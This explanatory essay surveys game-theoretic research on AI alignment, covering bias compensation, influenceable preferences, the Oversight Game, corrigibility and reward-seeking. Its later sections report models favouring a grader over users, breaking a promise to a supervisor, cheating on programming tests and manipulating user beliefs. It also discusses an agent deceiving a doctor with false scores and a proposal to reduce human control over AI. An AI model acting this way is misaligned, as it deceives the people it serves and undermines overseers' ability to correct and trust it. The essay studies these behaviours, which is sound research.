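An agent that wrongly assumes a bias can create the unfairness it is trying to prevent. In a hiring study described in TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice. When the AI favored one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. If an agent had expected these reviewers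 to be prejudiced and tilted its advice to compensate, it would probably have made fair decisions unfair.

### What happens when people receive debiased advice?

Removing a bias from an AI's own recommendations doesn't compensate for any bias in the user. But if users reject the fairer recommendations, a designer may be tempted to make the AI offset the users' bias as well.

In *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave 202 college students three recommended majors each, from either a standard system or one designed to remove gender stereotypes. A major scored 1 if the student would consider it, 0.5 if they were unsure and 0 if they would not. The average score was 0.372 for the standard system and 0.279 for the debiased one.

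Men accounted for most of the aversion to majors that students associated with the other gender. Their average score was 0.145 for majors they saw as female-dominated and 0.467 for those they saw as male-dominated, while women showed little difference. Hardly any participants had said they would avoid a career dominated by the other gender.

This aversion seems to explain only a small part of the overall result. Majors associated with the other gender made up 25% of the debiased recommendations and 15% of the standard ones. Across all participants, such majors scored 0.23, compared with 0.364 for majors associated with the student's own gender. Replacing 10% of recommendations should therefore lower the average by about 0.013, roughly a seventh of the observed 0.093 drop. The rest must have had another cause, perhaps recommendations that suited people less well.

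Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, identify a likely cause. The debiased system in the earlier study also left out a term for each major's popularity, so the two systems differed in more than gender bias. They repeated the experiment with comparable systems and a stronger debiasing method, using adult education courses and 762 valid responses from German speakers.

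Participants again rated the standard recommendations higher, but this time the preference came from women, while men showed no significant preference. Krause and colleagues suggest that this may be because women made up 74% of the training data, or because the courses weren't tied to careers. The two studies give reason to expect some resistance to debiased recommendations, but they don't show which users will resist or that prejudice is the reason.

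A system could compensate for this resistance by showing stereotype-breaking options more often. Based on the men's scores in the first study, it would have to show men more than three female-dominated majors for every male-dominated one to produce equal interest. Many of the added majors would match a student's interests less well than the majors they replaced.

Doing this silently would be paternalistic in a way that the doctor example is not, because the student lives with the consequences. The student may also have good reasons for the choice. Wang and colleagues point out that even an unbiased person might avoid a field where they expect discrimination.

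### Does open correction work?

An agent could instead tell people about the bias. In a follow-up survey by Wang and colleagues, 20 participants rated seven ways to make debiased recommendations more acceptable. They rated an explanation of fairness highest, at 4.2 out of 5, and information about the actual gender balance lowest, at 3.25.

Krause and colleagues tested such an explanation. Half of their participants read a short, general text about how AI systems pick up stereotypes, which said that the system had removed them. The text had no significant effect on how people rated the recommendations. A more specific explanation might do better, but the result shows that people's own accounts of what would persuade them are not very reliable.

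Giving people more time to think has not been a reliable remedy either. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested a way to reduce anchoring on an AI's advice by basing the time people had for each decision on the AI's confidence. The AI was right 60% of the time and people working alone 61.9%, but they tended to be right about different cases, so teams had room to do better. Teams still reached only 61%, or 61.9% when the AI also gave explanations. People working alone had more time on average, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the teams.

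These results are disappointing for openness, but none of the studies compared an open correction with a silent one for the same bias. They also tested fairly weak remedies. An agent in the doctor example could report the true 6 and add that the doctor operates on most patients who score 5 or 6, although the hospital's threshold is 7. The hospital could also require a second opinion for those patients. Neither option depends on the doctor's willingness to change.

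### What would justify silence?

Swaminathan and Danks argue that compensation is permissible under certain conditions, including that there is no other way to achieve the result. The requirements discussed here come from this section's examples and experiments, not from their paper, and the doctor example does not clearly meet most of them.

The team's goal must deserve priority over the human's. Preventing unnecessary surgery meets this requirement if the threshold of 7 reflects good medical evidence. But a hospital that wanted to save money could set the threshold at 9 and treat every doctor who disagreed as biased. A doctor who operates at 6 may also have noticed pain that the score leaves out. The agent can't use its reward to judge whether the doctor is wrong, because the reward already defines the doctor's behavior as a deficiency.

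The agent must also know how large the bias is and notice when it changes. The models Li and Yin used predicted people's decisions correctly between 65% and 79% of the time. This was enough to raise average accuracy, but an agent relying on such a model would often mispredict individual decisions.

Nobody else should rely on the false information. An exaggerated confidence level that disappears after one decision might meet this requirement, but an exaggerated severity score in a medical record doesn't, because nurses, insurers, researchers and other doctors may read it.

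The benefit of compensating has to outweigh the loss if the human discovers it. In the doctor example, honest scores lead to nine correct decisions out of eleven and compensation leads to eleven. Suppose that a doctor who discovers the deception ignores the agent from then on and gets only six right. Compared with honesty, compensation then gains two correct decisions for every eleven patients treated before the discovery and loses three for every eleven treated afterward. Over ten years, it does better than honesty only if the doctor doesn't find out for more than six years. The losses would be larger if the doctor's colleagues also stopped trusting their own systems.

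The condition that there is no other way may be the hardest to meet. An agent that has never told the doctor about the pattern can't know that telling them would fail, and the hospital has options that the agent lacks. If the doctor has misread the scale, an explanation should be enough. Secrecy is most useful when the doctor would object to the correction, but that is also when someone with authority most needs to settle the disagreement.

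Some people might agree in advance to let an AI compensate for their bias. A person who knows that they give too little weight to advice could ask an AI to display whatever confidence level makes their answers most accurate, without telling them the size of each adjustment. They would still see false numbers, but they would have chosen to. A doctor who wants to operate more often would have no reason to agree, and even if they did, their agreement would not cover a patient who reads the score.

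## What do the equilibrium results ask of an aligned AI agent?

An equilibrium can be poor for both players, like the hare outcome, or unfair to one, like the outcome where the human always plays B because the agent will never play A. It can also depend on a mistake, as when the agent in the approval model keeps flattering users because it wrongly infers that they would dislike honesty.

These problems need different solutions. Correct information would end the flattery, because an agent with the right model would choose honesty. It would not help the human who always plays B, because that human already understands the situation and needs the agent to behave differently. The hare hunters also have correct beliefs about each other, but they need a way to switch together.

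A designer also needs a standard for a human's welfare to judge which equilibrium is better for them. Setting this standard is hard when the human is biased, because their choices are then an unreliable guide to what is good for them, and the obvious alternative standards give conflicting results.

### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

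Suppose Alice gives too much weight to the next hour and underestimates how much she would enjoy a healthier meal. The assistant could order the burger, persuade her to try the healthier meal, or order the burger and soothe her worries about her health. The invented scores below show how three standards might rate these responses out of 10.

| Assistant's response | What Alice wants now | What she would want if well informed | How she would rate it a year later |
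|---|---|---|---|
| Order the burger | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Persuade her to try the healthier meal | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Order the burger and soothe her worries | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Each standard recommends a different response, and Alice's original instruction recommends a fourth, which is to refuse.

An assistant that follows Alice's current choices respects her right to run her own life, and it can observe what she chooses. But it also treats every bias as a preference. Informed preferences, which are what a person would choose without their errors, are meant to separate the two, though it is difficult to decide what counts as an error.

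The loss-averse stag hunter from earlier might face an agent that hunts stag 80% of the time. If we correct only the hunter's misjudged probabilities, stag is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 5.9, or about −0.4, to the hunter, and hare is worth 0. The agent should then accept the hunter's preference for hare. If we also remove the loss aversion, stag yields 3.2 points and hare yields 3, so the agent should encourage the hunter to switch. Both corrections produce an "informed" hunter, and we can't determine from psychology alone which one the agent should serve.

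An advantage of later endorsement is that people often understand their interests better in hindsight. The usual way of training chatbots resembles this standard, because people rate answers after reading them. But in Alice's case, the response with the highest later rating is the one that changes the person rating it.

### When the agent can change the preferences

In the model behind Alice's example, a person has a state of mind θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The reward *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for moving from situation *s* to *s*′ through action *a* depends on θ. The agent's actions can change θ, so the designer has to choose which θ to use before adding up the rewards.

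Suppose an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values seeing them at −100, but as a believer he would value them at +100 each time. Leaving him alone is worth 0. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, three rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him. If it judges the outcome only by his final values, it will convert him even when it plans one step ahead, because the converted Bob approves of what happened.

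Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he is already a believer, the system would keep him one and try to change him back if he later changed his mind. The initial standard can also lead the agent to change someone against their later wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate the life. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new preferences.

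Making the system more short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob if it counts his satisfaction at each moment, but it may show him clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose.

The most cautious proposal permits a policy only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to having no AI at all. This protects Bob, since the present Bob objects to conversion. It would also block much ordinary help, because one objecting version is enough to rule out a policy. The 2024 paper compares eight standards and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

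Later work has done more to broaden the models than to settle which standard to use. Cai and colleagues' framework treats human values as a hidden state that changes over time. It scores an AI system on the whole path instead of on each step, but someone still has to decide which paths deserve a high score.

In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people became more confident when a chatbot confirmed their guesses, even though few of them found the rule they were looking for. This suggests that an agent could easily win approval by changing its users' beliefs. If it were judged by how sure they feel afterward, it would learn to confirm what they already believe.

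A designer can avoid part of this problem by restricting how the agent influences people, without deciding which Alice is right. For example, the agent could be allowed to remind her of her earlier instruction, because that gives her a reason she can accept or reject, but not to soothe a justified worry, because that works only if she doesn't look into the worry.

### When is the agent's gain safe for the human?

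Even when the measure of the human's welfare is settled, an agent with its own payoff may gain at the human's expense. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent can't gain at the human's expense by taking more autonomy.

At each step of the game, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent either carries it out ("play") or consults the human first ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

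The result applies to potential games, in which a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. We can therefore write the payoffs as

*V*<sub>AI</sub> = Φ(π<sub>AI</sub>, π<sub>H</sub>) + *U*<sub>AI</sub>(π<sub>H</sub>) and *V*<sub>H</sub> = Φ(π<sub>AI</sub>, π<sub>H</sub>) + *U*<sub>H</sub>(π<sub>AI</sub>),

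where each *U* depends only on the other player's strategy. The "ask-burden" assumption is that *U*<sub>H</sub> doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking.

Under these conditions, the local alignment theorem guarantees that if the agent gains by switching from ask to play in one situation, the human does not lose. The switch leaves *U*<sub>AI</sub> unchanged, so the agent's gain must come from a rise in Φ. The human gets the same rise in Φ, and the switch does not lower *U*<sub>H</sub>.

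The ask-burden assumption can fail when someone values being consulted. Suppose an agent that books a trip gets a payoff of 2 if it goes ahead and 1 if it asks first, because asking takes time. The traveler gets 2 if the agent goes ahead and 6 if it asks, because they enjoy having a say, whether or not they change anything. This is a potential game in which Φ is 2 if the agent goes ahead and 1 if it asks. The rest of the traveler's payoff, *U*<sub>H</sub>, is 0 if the agent goes ahead and 5 if it asks. By not asking, the agent gains 1 and the traveler loses 4.

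Requiring a potential function may be an even stronger restriction. Suppose that when the agent asks, the traveler gains 4 by overseeing instead of trusting, because they can correct the booking. If overseeing makes no difference to the traveler's payoff when the agent plays, a potential function exists only if the agent's benefit from asking is also 4 higher when the traveler oversees than when they trust. An agent that dislikes correction doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

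Designers can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, but the theorem is then trivial, since whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati also propose a protocol in which overseeing always shuts the system down. They assume the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes the cases where a shutdown would be most useful, such as an action worth 5 to the agent and −5 to the human.

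The assumptions also allow less difference between the human's and the agent's payoffs than they seem to. In a one-step version of the shutdown game, a human who oversees after the agent asks loses the value the action would have had for the human. Oversight also increases the agent's loss from asking by the action's value to the agent. A potential function exists only if these two values are equal.

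A weaker guarantee applies when the players' rewards are nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent takes more autonomy, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this limit is 8. Rewards between 0 and 1 can total at most 20 with the same γ, so small differences can add up to a large loss over a long interaction.

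No human took part in the tests. In one, two copies of a language model played the agent and the human in 144 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The copies received the same reward but learned separately. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and its partner learned to oversee at nearly the same times. Two learners with a common goal can evidently learn when oversight is worth the effort. But a human overseer might get tired, misjudge the danger, or not share the agent's reward.

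### Should several agents defer to one human?

The Oversight Game extends the off-switch game, in which an agent that is unsure of the human's preferences has a reason to let the human intervene. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the first of two actions is right. The right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so taking the first action without asking has an expected value of 6. Asking a human who picks the right action with probability *p* has an expected value of 10*p*, so asking is better if *p* is above 60%.

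*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends this reasoning to situations with more than one agent. An agent is corrigible if it lets a human correct it. In one case, an agent defends a computer network against an adversary and can ask a human who has seen the adversary's move. If the human is always right, the agent should ask whenever it is unsure which action is better. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone. If the human always picks the worse action, the agent should never ask.

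In another case, two robots can ask the same human. When the robots can't get in each other's way, they ask more readily as the human becomes more reliable. But when their interests may conflict, for some beliefs they ask more often as the human becomes less reliable.

The calculation behind this result includes an impossible pair of payoffs. In the game where the robots' interests conflict, their payoffs always add up to 5. Yet when both ask a perfectly reliable human, the calculation gives each robot 4, the best outcome it could get on its own. A real human would have to favor one robot or find a compromise. Asking the human would still be useful, but the human would need a standard of fairness to settle the conflict.

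An agent that defers because it is uncertain also defers less as it becomes more confident. With honest scores, the doctor in the last section decides nine of eleven cases correctly, or 82%. An agent that was more than 82% sure of its own judgment, and considered only the chance of being right, would stop deferring to the doctor. This is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified, but an overconfident agent would stop deferring when it most needs correction.

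### Whose payoff do trained models pursue?

The results so far take the agent's payoff as given. In practice, developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that an automated grader scores highly. The trained model may pursue what its users or developers want, or just high scores from the grader. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what people want.

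*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a user's request conflicts with what a grader rewards. The user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a more systematic test. The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents about coding style and used them to train two copies of a model. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style and users prefer the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. A model that follows its users would write in the style users prefer in both cases, while one that follows the grader would write in the style graders reward.

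The documents had to present the two as conflicting because models tend to assume that everyone agrees. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read only that European law favored a certain style. It inferred that the leaders wanted that style too and adopted it.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader over users, developers and a fictional European law. Choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

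Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made its honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. A test that the model recognized as a test of honesty might therefore give a falsely reassuring result.

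Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on fictional documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't notice. Because the versions tested had no safety training, we can't use the percentages to predict how the released o3 would behave. However, the paper also cites related signs in a newer model. An Anthropic report found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts didn't mention grading. This awareness doesn't by itself show that the model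 was pursuing the grader's approval.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to the pursuit of reward are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

Applying the equilibrium results requires deciding which payoff to assign the agent. If an agent pursues a grader's approval, its best responses are best for the human only where the grader's judgment matches the human's welfare. The guarantees for shared payoffs would then apply to the grader's score rather than to the human's welfare.

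### Serving, sharing and mutual regard

One view is that an aligned agent should simply serve a human's goal, as in an assistance game. For example, if the agent in the preferred-option game favors B only because of a programming accident, always choosing A is not unfair. This view is less helpful when the human's goal harms someone else, as the doctor's preference for surgery harms patients.

When several people have a stake, the agent needs a fair way to choose among outcomes. Cai and colleagues survey methods that combine people's payoffs using a measure of social welfare or a bargaining rule. They note that the results depend heavily on which measure the designer picks.

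Suppose one plan gives two colleagues 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. Adding the payoffs favors the first plan, 12 to 10. Multiplying them, as in Nash's bargaining rule, favors the second, 25 to 20, assuming that both colleagues get 0 if they don't agree. If the second colleague's payoffs are measured on a scale ten times larger, the sums become 30 and 55, which reverses their ranking, while the products become 200 and 250 and keep the same order. Multiplication avoids comparing the colleagues' scales, but it makes the outcome depend on what each person could get without an agreement, so a person with few alternatives may do badly.

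Whichever rule the designer uses, people may misreport their preferences to influence the result. A fair rule also doesn't ensure that the players reach the outcome it selects. If that outcome isn't an equilibrium, some player can gain by departing from it.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose mutual regard instead of one-sided altruism, which they consider unstable because a capable AI that gets nothing in return has no lasting reason to cooperate. They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI could become a subject with moral status, and that humans should then negotiate with it and gradually reduce their control.

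Their proposal draws on the Berge equilibrium, in which each player chooses what is best for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 3 if the partner cooperates, and from 1 to 5 if the partner defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only Berge equilibrium.

Two considerate players could still fail to reach the outcome they both prefer. In the preferred-option game, matching on A and matching on B are both Berge equilibria, since neither player can help the other by mismatching. In the stag hunt, both players hunting hare is also a Berge equilibrium, because a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does.

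Mossakowski and Grass list three further requirements:

- Each side must know the other's payoffs.
- Each must believe that the other is trying to help.
- Each must be able to detect and respond to betrayal.

They concede that current AI development meets none of them. They suggest moral preferences as a more robust alternative, meaning that people value following their own norms apart from any material reward. They also suggest that a publicly negotiated constitution could coordinate humans and AI, much as the shared signal does in a correlated equilibrium.

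The case for mutual regard depends on whether the AI has interests that matter morally. If it does, an arrangement in which it only serves would be unjust, but if it doesn't, any weight given to its payoff is taken away from people's. Mossakowski and Grass accept that one of their own criteria, a subject's special knowledge of its own mental states, can't be checked from outside.

Their separate argument about stability is weaker for an agent whose only payoff is the human's welfare, because such an agent already has a reason to cooperate and nothing to bargain for. However, the o3 results suggest that training doesn't reliably produce agents like that.

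### Do payoffs leave out what matters morally?

A common objection is that an action's value in a payoff model depends only on its results, so the model leaves out promises, consent and honesty. In the doctor example, a false score and an honest explanation that lead to the same operations earn the agent the same reward, even though most people would see an important difference between them.

The usual reply is that payoffs can represent anything a player cares about, including how an outcome is reached. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 2 more points than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 more if the partner defects. A player who values following a norm of cooperation at more than 2 points will therefore cooperate whatever the partner does. A designer could likewise subtract points from the doctor's agent for every false score.

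This reply shows that game theory can describe moral motives, but it doesn't settle how many points the designer should assign to honesty. If the number is finite, a large enough gain from dishonesty would outweigh it.

The Oversight Game illustrates how high that price may have to be. Overman and Bayati give a formula for the penalty that makes every optimal policy safe:

λ > (*c*<sub>ask</sub> + *c*<sub>over</sub>)/((1 − γ)η),

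where *c*<sub>ask</sub> and *c*<sub>over</sub> are the costs of asking and overseeing, and every unsafe policy has at least a probability η of causing a violation. If both costs are 0.1, γ is 0.99 and η is 1%, the penalty must exceed 2,000. Even that can be too low, because the formula doesn't discount violations that happen later. A violation 100 steps away would count for only 37% of the penalty.

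The alternative, which Overman and Bayati also use, is to remove unacceptable strategies first and look for an equilibrium among the rest. If the players share a reward and at least one pair of strategies is completely safe, some safe pair requires the least oversight. At that pair, neither player can reduce oversight alone without risking a violation.

The same approach could rule out false reports in the doctor example. The agent could still tell the doctor whether to operate, and under the assumptions in the last section, the doctor would follow this advice. But the rule would need to cover more than false statements, because a chatbot that reported only facts could still mislead simulated users by choosing which ones to report.
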